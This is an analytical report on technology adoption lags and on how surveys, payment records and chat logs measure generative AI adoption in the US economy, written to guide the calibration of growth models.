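Adoption lags have been getting shorter for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn found that when one technology came ten years after another, its average lag was 4.3 years shorter. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before computers or postwar globalization could have caused it.

Chatbots now reach countries with almost no lag, although the past trend toward shorter lags is weak evidence for this. A growth model of a leading economy depends much more on how fast AI spreads after it arrives, and the spread of past technologies after arrival has sped up far less.

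### A longer list of technologies

Fink and colleagues, economists at the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), repeated the exercise with newer technologies. Their 31 technologies have a mean lag of 41 years, and the table shows some of them.

| Technology | Invention date used | Mean lag (years) | Countries with a usable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
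| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 71 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 32 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 23 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, which doesn't match this table. Only 3G and 4G are that recent, and their estimated lags average about five years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years, so the abstract may have the wrong date. The table is the better source for a lag for recent technologies.

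### Extrapolating to 2022

Fink and colleagues also fitted a trend to the logarithm of the lag:

ln(lag) = constant − slope × (year of invention − 1820)

For all countries together, the constant is 4.350 and the slope is 0.0111. If generative AI dates from ChatGPT's release in 2022, 202 years after 1820, then ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × 202 = 2.108, so the lag is 8.2 years. The same calculation with the other regressions gives very different lags.

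| Technologies behind the trend | Lag in 2022, all countries | Lag in 2022, advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 8.2 years | 10.0 years |
| Invented before 1990 | 10.9 years | 11.6 years |
| Invented after 1990 | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |

Extending Comin and Hobijn's linear trend to generative AI gives a negative adoption lag. They estimate an average lag of eight years for the internet, invented in 1983. Subtracting 0.43 years for each later year of invention brings the lag to zero for technologies invented in about 2002 and to minus nine years for those invented in 2022. If generative AI is dated to 2022, the average country would have adopted it in 2013, before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn noted that the trend could not continue forever.

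Part of the disagreement comes from whether the trend is taken to be linear or logarithmic. A linear trend shortens lags by the same number of years every decade, while a logarithmic one shortens them by the same percentage, here about 10%. The two reductions were similar when lags were around fifty years. With a lag of eight years, the linear trend removes more than four years in a decade and the logarithmic trend less than one.

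The rest comes from the choice of technologies and countries. The lag halves every 62 years on the all-technology slope and every 12 years on the post-1990 slope. But the only post-1990 technologies are 2G, 3G and 4G, so the 1.6-year figure is an extrapolation from three generations of mobile network. The advanced-economy figure in that row is weaker still, because it rests on 12 estimates and the margin of error on its slope includes zero.

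Advanced economies started with shorter lags, which have halved about every century, while developing economies' lags have halved about every 57 years. The two fitted lines cross around 1980, and after that they imply that rich countries adopt new technologies later than poor ones. The individual estimates don't show this, so the lines can be badly wrong for recent technologies even though they fit the two centuries as a whole tolerably.

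Taking logarithms also removes some of the fastest adopters from the regression, because a lag of zero or less has no logarithm. This excludes 38 of the 1,275 usable estimates, including 8 of the 98 for mobile networks, and probably makes the extrapolated lags somewhat too long.

The equation that gives a lag of 8.2 years for AI fits past technologies loosely. Among advanced economies, the year of invention explains only a fifth of the variation in log lags. The equation gives 14 years for anything invented in 1973, which is right for personal computers and cellphones, but electric cars took 37. It gives about 17 years for solar power, which took 56, and more than nine for 4G, which took two. If the estimate for AI could be wrong by similar factors, the lag could be anywhere from 2 to 26 years.

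### What steepens the trend

Some of the shortening would appear even if lags had never changed. Suppose that for every technology in history, the average wait before a country adopted it was 30 years, and each country that had not yet adopted it had the same chance of doing so every year. An economist looking back from 2023 can average only the waits that have already ended. That average would be 28 years for a technology invented in 1900, 16 years for one invented in 1983, and 6.5 years for one invented in 2009.

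This bias, called truncation, can't be the whole explanation. Every pre-1950 technology in Comin and Hobijn's list was at least a century old when their data ended, so truncation can have little effect on them, yet the slope among those technologies is about the same. Mobile coverage has also largely leveled off worldwide, according to Fink and colleagues, so few late-adopting countries can be missing from the 4G average.

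The choice of technologies is harder to correct for. Following earlier work, Fink and colleagues included only major technologies that rich and poor countries both use widely, which rules out failures. It also favors fast adoption among recent inventions, because one from 2009 has had less than two decades to become widely used, compared with two centuries for one from 1825. For example, even the fastest countries in the sample adopted electric cars more than thirty years after 1973. A list drawn up in 2000 would have left them out, and every 1973 technology on it would have had a short adoption lag. Some invention from 2005 may now be missing for the same reason.

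Researchers also choose the invention dates by hand. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype and solar power from a silicon cell at Bell Labs, but mobile networks from the day the service opened to the public, in Finland, Japan and Norway. Years of development therefore count toward the lag for solar power but not for 4G. If 4G were dated from the first cellphone in 1973, its lag would be 38 years, one year longer than the electric car's.

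Dating generative AI from ChatGPT follows the mobile convention. Starting instead from the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, would add five years to any measured lag without changing how people adopted the technology.

The mobile series also differ from the rest in counting the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. 4G was an upgrade to an existing system, and operators could often install it on masts they already had, for customers who already owned phones. Only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data gave a usable lag, perhaps because the data begin nine years after launch and because coverage cannot exceed 100%, while the model assumes that use keeps growing.

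Excluding the mobile networks raises the extrapolated lag for all countries only modestly, from about 8 years to 11, so the recent acceleration depends on them but the long-run shortening doesn't. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) nevertheless concluded in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* that each generation of technology spreads "exponentially faster" than the last, which their own estimates for solar power and electric cars contradict.

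### Arriving sooner is not spreading faster

Shorter lags don't make the diffusion curve steeper, and a model of the United States needs no arrival lag for chatbots. The modeler therefore needs to know whether the speed k has also risen.

Adoption lags have shortened for household goods. Fink and colleagues summarize a study by the marketing scholar Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical products that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributed the change to rising incomes, low unemployment, changes in where and how households lived, and features of the products themselves, such as whether they could use existing infrastructure. If those are the causes, the calendar year is only a proxy for them.

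The two best workplace records show no such shortening. Factory motors and office computers had the same 10–90 time, about 31 years, even though their midpoints were 67 years apart. If adoption speeds at work had doubled every 35 years, roughly the rate for household goods, computers would have taken about eight years. One likely reason for the difference is that a business gets little from a new technology until it reorganizes its work, while a family can use a microwave oven without changing the rest of the kitchen. This comparison covers only two technologies, measured in different units, and the result for computers depends on a ceiling of 60% of workers.

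Farming doesn't show a clear acceleration either. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of American cotton land and five to reach the same share in South Africa, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. But farmers in the best districts of Iowa switched to hybrid corn at a similar pace in the 1930s.

Comin and colleagues found that countries converged three times as fast in their use of technologies developed since 1925 as in their use of older ones. A global model could therefore reasonably let slower regions catch up sooner with AI than they did with electricity. It would be a mistake to raise the leading country's k on this evidence, which concerns differences between countries.

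### The case that AI will spread faster

Generative AI reaches people through devices they already own, whereas homes could not use electricity until power stations and wiring were in place. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic to generative AI tools at launch but only about 25% a month later. By mid-2023, ChatGPT alone had around 500 million monthly users. This is strong evidence for an arrival lag near zero and for fast growth in first use.

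Rapid growth in access to a tool is weak evidence about work, because a firm can have the tool for years before it changes what its employees do. Some of the most striking figures for AI measure only access. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fitted growth curves to several technologies and found that language AI had skipped the slow start of phones, computers and electric cars. But it counted all speakers of any language that had a ready-to-use conversational model, so a single English model would add every English speaker at once, including those who had never opened it.

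#### Falling prices

If adoption depends mainly on price, as in the probit models described earlier, then AI should spread very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. By their estimate, that is six times as fast as the price of computing power fell, and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity fell in the century to 1973. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

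The price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. And users don't stay at a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because larger models and longer reasoning offset the lower prices.

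A bigger problem is that the price of AI is only part of what a firm pays to adopt it. Suppose that handing a process over to AI costs $100,000, of which $20,000 pays for the AI and $80,000 for redesigning the work, training staff and checking results. A 13-fold cut in the price of AI would reduce the total to about $81,500, and a second 13-fold cut would save only about $1,400 more. I expect falling prices to speed up adoption a great deal where people can use AI without reorganizing their work, and much less where reorganization is most of the cost, unless AI could do the reorganizing too.

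#### AI that installs itself

Probably the best reason to expect AI to break with the historical pattern is that it can help with the kind of reorganization that slowed the adoption of electric motors and computers. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, document the existing procedure and test the new one. The evidence is strongest in software. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that spending on AI coding inside OpenAI has risen sharply, which suggests that at least one firm is already giving AI much of this kind of work.

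OpenAI is also about the easiest case for adoption, because its staff know the models well and its work is largely code. Elsewhere, much of the delay comes from people deciding who is liable for mistakes, who may see which data and whose job will change. Suppose λ is 0.07, as for motors and computers, which makes the average wait for a task about 14 years. If half the wait is technical work and AI does that part ten times as fast, the average wait falls to just under eight years and λ rises to 0.13. Even if AI did the technical half instantly, λ would only double to 0.14.

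A modeler who finds this argument convincing should let λ rise as AI improves, instead of starting with a high value. The AI of 2023 could do very little of its own integration, and later improvements can't undo the delays that had already occurred.

#### Firms built around AI

New firms can avoid reorganization by designing their work around AI from the start. David and Wright's account of electrification gives this some support, because new firms had no serviceable old factories to protect.

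A partial-adjustment model can include this effect by adding the two rates. If existing firms automate 7% of the waiting tasks each year, and AI-first rivals take over a further 3% by winning customers, λ is 0.10 and the average wait falls from 14 years to 10. But the historical value of 0.07 comes from national totals, which already include new factories and offices, so only turnover beyond the historical rate should be added. Rivals also need customers, money and often licenses, and they can't easily displace a public hospital or a tax office.

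### The case that AI will spread slower

AI can do well on benchmarks and still be too unreliable for a job. In a November 2026 test listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A manager who has to check everything an AI produces may save little by using it.

Reliability is improving, though, and it should be modeled through the automatable share, f, rather than through λ. If AI can't yet do a task to the required standard, the task is outside f. A modeler who excludes the task from f and also lowers λ because AI is unreliable counts the same obstacle twice. Only the delay that remains after AI has become good enough, such as the time managers take to believe it, should affect λ.

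#### Reorganizing work

Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm, argue that economists confuse four rates: how fast AI becomes able to do tasks, how fast firms give workers the tools, how fast firms redesign work to benefit from them, and how fast AI replaces workers. Firms have supplied the tools much faster than they have redesigned the work, and productivity depends on the redesign.

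They nevertheless forecast fast gains, expecting AI to add about $1.5 trillion to American output within five years and $2 trillion in the long run. If the gains began from zero and followed partial adjustment, reaching three-quarters of the total in five years would require λ = 0.28. With the 0.07 from motors and computers, only about 30% of the gains would arrive in that time. Someone can therefore accept that reorganization is the bottleneck and still expect a fast path, if they think reorganization will be quick. Their forecast implies adjustment four times as fast as the historical evidence does.

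Verschuere and Cameron also put ceilings on automation, from 12% of construction work to 75% of customer service, and claim that better models will not raise them. That claim seems too strong, because the ceilings on hybrid corn adoption depended on seed quality and the price of corn, and some of the physical and regulatory limits on AI could change as robots improve or laws change.

#### AI as a normal technology

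*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broadest argument for slow adoption. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change slowly even if AI methods improve quickly. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. As evidence, they note that organizations making high-stakes predictions about people still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

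The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't determine the length of the lag for AI. Electricity, computers and the internet are all normal technologies, yet the curves fitted earlier take anywhere from 11 to 69 years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, depending on the unit and the ceiling chosen. None of the three could help with its own adoption, as AI might. Danger also slows adoption much more for some tasks than for others. A hospital has good reasons to wait years before trusting an AI diagnosis, but those reasons hardly apply to a marketing department that wants a draft.

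Sarma and colleagues report median forecasts from surveys of AI researchers of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to deploy them. The 69-year gap overstates the adoption lag for a typical task, because full automation requires even the last tasks to be automated. If "full" means 99% of tasks, reaching that share in 69 years requires λ = 0.067, very close to the value from motors and computers. If it means 99.9%, λ is 0.10.

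I wouldn't put much weight on the match. The survey is from 2023, and the same gap was 104 years in the previous one. Changing the wording of a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. The difference between two medians also may not equal the delay any individual respondent had in mind.

### Choosing a reference class

These arguments mostly concern different kinds of AI use, so a single reference class for all of AI will be wrong for much of it. WIPO's main distinction is whether a technology needs new infrastructure. Language models spread quickly over the existing internet, whereas electric cars had to wait for charging stations. Uses of AI also differ in how they are regulated and how far they require work to be reorganized.

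| Kind of use | Closest precedents | What to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A person consults a chatbot | Internet, mobile networks | An arrival lag near zero and fast first use |
| A firm rebuilds a process around AI | Factory motors, office computers | An arrival lag near zero in leading countries, k of 0.14–0.16 |
| AI does work that needs official approval | Genetically modified crops | A fixed delay for approval, then possibly fast adoption |
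| AI runs new physical equipment | Electric cars, solar power | A long delay if the clock starts at the prototype, then a speed set by construction |

The third row combines an approval period with an adoption period. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval, according to WIPO, yet American cotton farmers then needed ten years to plant them on 80% of their land. A single slow curve through both periods would show adoption starting too early and then rising too gradually. Waits in the fourth row can be even longer. Clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach 1% of their market. Nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France, while a newer way of making iron took 60.

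When choosing a historical precedent for AI adoption, how the AI is used can matter more than what kind of technology it is. An AI that controls warehouse robots is software, but the buyer still has to install the robots, so the spread of solar panels may be a better guide to its adoption than the spread of the internet. Someone asking a chatbot to rewrite an email has no equipment to install, so the spread of factory motors is a poor guide to that use.

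Most models will have to combine several classes, and averaging their speeds overstates adoption. Suppose 30% of automatable tasks need only a chat window, with λ = 0.3, and the other 70% need reorganized work, with λ = 0.07. If the automatable share stays fixed, AI is doing 44% of these tasks after five years and 83% after twenty. Using the weighted average rate of 0.139 instead gives 50% and 94%. The error grows because AI takes over the easy tasks first, leaving mostly slow ones. A modeler who fits one λ to the first few years of AI adoption will make the same mistake, since most of the tasks adopted in those years are easy ones.

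## What generative AI surveys measure

Three surveys of AI adoption in the American economy at the end of 2025 found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of workers had employers that used it. A modeler who calibrated the wrong variable to one of these numbers could start the model more than four times too high or too low.

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the three surveys for the Federal Reserve Board.

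| | Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Real-Time Population Survey | Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Who answers | Someone at the firm | Adults aged 18–64 | Senior executives |
| What counts | AI in any business function | Generative AI for one's job | Any of seven AI technologies at the firm |
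| Period | Last two weeks | None given | Current use |
| Weighting | Each firm counts once | Matched to the population | By number of employees |
| Result | 18% of firms | 41% of workers | Firms with 78% of workers |

### Where the gap comes from

Surveys can disagree this much even if everybody answers correctly. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, one has 910 employees and the other nine have ten each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 400 of its employees use it. Counting firms gives 10% adoption, counting workers who use AI gives 40%, and weighting firms by employment gives 91%.

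American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. Allen concludes that the unit counted and the mix of firms sampled are probably the biggest reasons for the gap.

The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the rate from 18% to 32%. Weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the Census and executive surveys. Another 24 points come from the definition of AI. The executives were asked about seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning. Firms that used any of them employed 78% of workers, but firms that used large language models employed only 54%. That leaves 22 points, between 32% and 54%. The like-for-like gap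 is larger because the Census question isn't limited to language models.

The mix of firm sizes doesn't explain the rest either. Allen reports that language-model use in the executive survey was similar in every size class except the largest. Average use was 46% unweighted and 54% weighted, which implies rates of roughly 66% at firms with at least 250 employees and 39% at smaller ones. The Census rates were much lower even six months later. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of the largest firms and about 20% of all firms used AI in spring 2026.

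The remaining possible explanations are who answered the surveys and what they were asked. Executives may know more about their firms' AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, but only 10–11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firms used AI. Even if all of those firms did, the Census rate would have stayed below 30%. A checklist of technologies also reminds people of uses they might forget when answering a single yes-or-no question. Allen adds that Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use. The three surveys can't separate these effects.

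A further comparison suggests the Census survey misses real use. Bonney and colleagues asked firms if their workers used AI for work tasks, and the firms that said yes employed 41% of workers. But 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI themselves. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses it. Government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out, could account for some of the discrepancy. More likely, many firms don't know what their staff do with chatbots. Allen doubts that hidden use still matters much, because executives report such high rates, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the lower Census figures.

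### Asking workers

The Real-Time Population Survey has measured Americans' use of generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, modeled it on the Current Population Survey, which the government used to track computer use from 1984 to 2003. The government asked, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", and dropped "directly" in 2001. The question in the newer survey is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and it follows a short definition that names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

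About 5,000 people answer each wave online. They come from a commercial panel of 15 million volunteers, so they are not a random sample. The survey company invites people in proportions that match the population by age, sex, education, income and other traits, and removes those who answer suspiciously fast. Bick and colleagues then adjust the weights so that the sample also matches the government survey on employment and occupation.

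Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as comfort with computers. Bick and colleagues therefore compared their results from the Real-Time Population Survey with other surveys. A December 2024 survey using a different online panel found that 27.1% of workers used generative AI at work, against 26.5% in theirs. The Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, against 29% in the Real-Time Population Survey later that year. These checks make a large upward bias from the online sample unlikely, at least in 2024.

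The survey also has a downward bias, because it counts only the use people are aware of. Someone whose email program suggests replies may not think of that as generative AI.

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives these readings for August 2026:

- 60.8% of adults aged 18–64 used generative AI for any purpose.
- 40.5% of workers used it for their job.
- Workers spent 5.3% of all work hours using it.
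- It saved them time equal to 2.1% of all work hours.

The share of workers had been 45% in May. With roughly 3,500 workers in each wave, sampling error alone would seldom produce a fall that large. Use at work may really have declined, or the panel may have changed. Until later waves show which explanation is right, a range of 40–45% is a safer calibration target than either figure alone.

Estimates for the same date have also changed between versions. The 2024 working paper estimated use at work at 26.5% for August and November 2024 combined, while the figures in Allen's note imply 31% for November 2024. A modeler who compared the older estimate with a recent one would probably overstate growth, so all estimates should come from the tracker's current series.

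#### Any use, weekly use and daily use

The question about use at work has no time limit, so a person who tried a chatbot once, months earlier, could reasonably answer yes. Follow-up questions cover how recently and how often people used it. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers reported using generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week.

Gallup uses a lower threshold for counting someone as an AI user. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports that half of the employees Gallup surveyed used AI in their role "at least a few times a year", but only 13% used it daily, almost the same share as in the Real-Time Population Survey. Daily users are easier to count consistently than occasional users, whose number changes with the survey's wording. Daily use may therefore be the better target for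 a model of working practices, even though it gives a much lower number.

#### Hours used and hours saved

Surveys estimate hours of use by asking people how many days they used generative AI in the last week and for how long on those days. The early surveys used broad answer bands, such as 15–59 minutes, so they could place the share of work hours spent using AI only between 1% and 5%. To estimate time saved, surveys ask users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical week, and people may overestimate the time saved by a tool they like.

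Dividing both August figures by the 40.5% of workers who use AI gives averages per user. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they use AI for about 13% of their working time, or five hours of a 40-hour week, and save about two hours. Each hour of AI use saves about 24 minutes.

The 2.1% figure is the closest to a growth model's definition of the deployed share. It means that for every 100 hours people worked, AI did work that would have taken them another 2.1 hours. The 5.3% figure is the time people spend working with AI, much of which is still their own labor.

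Neither figure measures a gain in output, because workers might use the saved time to do more work or to take a longer break. The estimates also leave out AI agents that run unattended, unless users count the hours those agents saved.

### Is generative AI spreading faster than the PC?

Because the two questions are similar, Bick and colleagues could compare generative AI with computers directly. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25% of workers used a computer at work. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, about 27% used generative AI at work. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described this adoption as about as fast as the PC's, while the later journal version describes it as faster. Harvard's tracker now shows that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

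That ratio is accurate for the measure it uses. The 1989 and 1993 computer surveys imply that use at work passed 44% during 1992, about eleven years after the IBM PC came out. Generative AI took three and a half years to reach that level, from November 2022 to May 2026, or about three times as fast. Using the lower August reading, the ratio is a little over two and a half.

Generative AI spread faster than computers whichever start dates we use, but the size of its lead varies. Bick and colleagues note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977. If we count computer adoption from that year, generative AI spread more than four times as fast. The researchers chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the first mass-market product of each kind, so the dates are not especially authoritative. If we instead count from the transformer in 2017 and the first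 microprocessor-based computer in 1973, generative AI still spread about twice as fast.

Mainframe users gave computers a head start in the 1984 survey, so they can't be the reason generative AI looks faster.

The difference in cost is a more serious problem. A firm that wanted computers in 1984 had to buy expensive hardware, and presumably did so only if it expected to use it heavily. A worker today can open a free chatbot twice a month and count as a user. As Bick and colleagues point out, similar adoption rates don't imply similar benefits. Price may also explain much of the gap in use outside work, where 34% of adults used generative AI in 2024 but only 5% used a computer at home in 1984.

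A ratio of three is therefore reasonable evidence about first use by workers. Multiplying the speed of office computing by three and applying the result to the deployed share would be a mistake, because that share also depends on how quickly firms reorganize their work.

### Widespread but shallow

The Real-Time Population Survey added questions about individual tasks in August 2025. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a government database to find the ten most important tasks for each respondent's occupation. Respondents marked the tasks they did in their job, and users of generative AI then marked the ones it regularly helped with. The results pool four waves, from August 2025 to May 2026.

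Adoption rates exceeded 20% in more than 80% of occupations, but exceeded 70% in only about 15%. They ranged from 5% among animal caretakers to 87% among computer scientists. Rates were lower for individual tasks, and only 2.8% of tasks had rates above 50%. The task with the highest rate was reading documents for technical information, where 61% of the people who did it used AI.

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They report how many tasks fall in each ten-point band of adoption, giving common tasks more weight. Placing each task at the midpoint of its band gives a rough estimate that AI helps with about 20% of all worker-task pairs.

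The figures for American workers get smaller as the measure moves from use to time saved. About 40–45% use AI at work, it helps with about 20% of their tasks, they spend 5.3% of their hours using it, and it saves 2.1% of their hours. A model's starting deployed share would be about twenty times higher if it were set to the first figure instead of the last.

All of these questions miss tasks that firms have handed over entirely to AI, because workers don't report using AI for tasks they no longer do. The omission probably matters little so far. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI, and that two-thirds of the firms using it did so only to help people with tasks. But if full automation becomes common, the reported rate of use could fall while the deployed share rises.

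#### Differences between people

The task explains only about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for what. Adding a separate term for each worker raises this to 44%, while age, sex, race and education together add very little. Two people who do the same task often differ because one uses AI for almost everything and the other barely uses it.

Bick and colleagues suspect that learning plays a part. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. But this could simply reflect enthusiasm, since keen people start early.

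To avoid this problem, they looked at people whose other tasks were ones AI often helps with. When AI use on those other tasks was ten percentage points higher, use on a given task was 5.4 to 7 points higher. The estimate becomes unreliable when they compare only people in the same detailed occupation, because those people do nearly the same tasks. The evidence for the learning account is therefore suggestive. If the account is right, existing users will keep increasing their use even after the number of users levels off.

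The survey also tests exposure scores, the usual source for the automatable share. The best score explained about half of the variation in adoption between occupations. Its largest errors were in clerical work. It predicted that 54% of receptionists would be using AI, but only 7.6% were. Confidential data, fixed procedures and limited computer skills could explain the gap. A model that applies the same adjustment rate to every occupation would probably show clerical work being automated too early.

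### Asking firms

The Census Bureau's survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, split into six rotating groups so that each business is contacted once every twelve weeks. It leaves out farms and businesses without employees. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of around 10%, which produced about 117,000 responses between November 2025 and February 2026. The large sample reduces random error but can't remove bias if AI users are more or less likely than nonusers to reply.

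The Census Bureau changed the wording of its AI question in November 2025, so the rates before and after the change are not directly comparable. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the rate was 3.7% at first and about 10% by late 2025. The new question asked about "any business function", so an accounting firm that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer yes. The rate jumped to about 18%.

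No single conversion factor can join the two series. Allen found that the new wording raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, where AI was probably used more in the office than on the production line. A modeler who treated the jump as growth would conclude that adoption had nearly doubled within a few weeks.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the most recent national figure as 24.6%, for September 21 to October 4, 2026. The first survey with the new wording found 17.3%. The rate remains much higher at large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the last six surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 33.5% for those with 100 to 249. He also reports that an executive order issued in September has affected the Bureau, so anyone extending the series should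 check the question's wording in each new release.

Weighting Willison's averages by employment gives roughly 34%, which is probably too low because it treats firms with 300 and 300,000 employees alike. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50–60% were already using AI in the winter.

The Census survey also asks firms about their plans, and the answers have become more accurate. TechInformed describes a study by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which found that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were using it. Modelers could therefore use near-term plans to check a model's first year.

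Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. In the winter supplement, 57% of them used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52%, while production and distribution were among the least common.

#### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American answers came from the same Atlanta Fed survey that produced the 78% figure, so the two figures aren't independent.

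More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This average covers chief executives and finance directors, not their staff. It is well below the five hours implied for the average user in the Real-Time Population Survey. Executives may have less work that suits a chatbot, or the two surveys may measure time differently.

More than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. Those shares include firms that didn't use AI. If every reported effect came from a firm that did, up to one in seven AI-using firms saw a change in employment and about one in six saw a change in productivity. The same correction applies to the Census winter supplement, in which 95.7% of firms said AI hadn't changed their employment in the past six months. Only 18% of firms were using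 AI, so as many as a quarter of the users could have seen employment rise or fall because of it.

Most adopters had still seen no effect. Either a payoff interval of several years or small benefits from the technology would produce this result, and these surveys can't distinguish between the two. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

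### Payments, chats and user counts

Records of behavior don't depend on memory or on how people read a question, but each covers only some users. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's rate for September 2026 as 55.9%, from a sample of more than 85,000 businesses. That is more than twice the Census rate for about the same time.

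Ramp's customers chose modern software to manage their expenses, so they are probably quicker than most firms to buy AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as more than half of "all businesses". Payment data also miss free accounts and AI bundled with other software, but a thousand-person company counts as an adopter if it buys a single subscription.

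Adoption rates are higher still in surveys of large organizations. Benaich cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI. More than a third of respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, so this figure is very weak evidence about the typical firm.

#### Chat logs

AI companies can also sort their users' conversations by task. The best-known example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers conversations with Claude. These logs contain no information about people who don't use the product, so they can't give an adoption rate. Even the mix of tasks needs careful reading. Bick and colleagues show that a task's share of chats is proportional to

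workers who do the task × share of them who use AI for it × chats per use

If two tasks have the same number of workers and the same adoption rate, but the first takes ten messages and the second takes one, the first will appear ten times as often in a log that counts messages.

The software that sorts chats into tasks usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it may count a lawyer's work on a contract as editing written material rather than drafting a legal document. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. The task shares from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are only weakly correlated with one another and with the survey, with all correlations below 0.4. The early OpenAI and Anthropic releases also left out accounts provided by employers, where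 much of the most intensive work may take place.

Logs are more useful when combined with a survey. If each task takes about the same number of chats, the total productivity gain equals the economy-wide adoption rate times the average gain per task, with each task weighted by its share of chats. The survey supplies the adoption rate and the logs supply the weights.

Google's logs also suggest shallow use. LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) reports that AI was used in a median of 21% of tasks even in occupations that had adopted it.

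User counts are the crudest of these records. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in December 2024, but that total combined students, hobbyists and office workers. It excluded people who used only other products, and adding up several companies' totals would count many people twice.

### Matching measures to model variables

None of these measures gives the automatable share or the ceiling. The table lists each measure's latest level and its proper use for the variables it does inform.

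| Measure | Latest level | Can stand for | Cannot stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, counting firms | 24.6%, September–October 2026 | Share of firms that have adopted AI | Share of workers or tasks |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | 32%, November 2025–January 2026 | Low estimate of the share of workers at firms that use AI | Share of workers who use it |
| Executive survey, weighted by employment | 54% for language models, 78% for any AI, November 2025 | High estimate of workers' access to AI | Deployed share |
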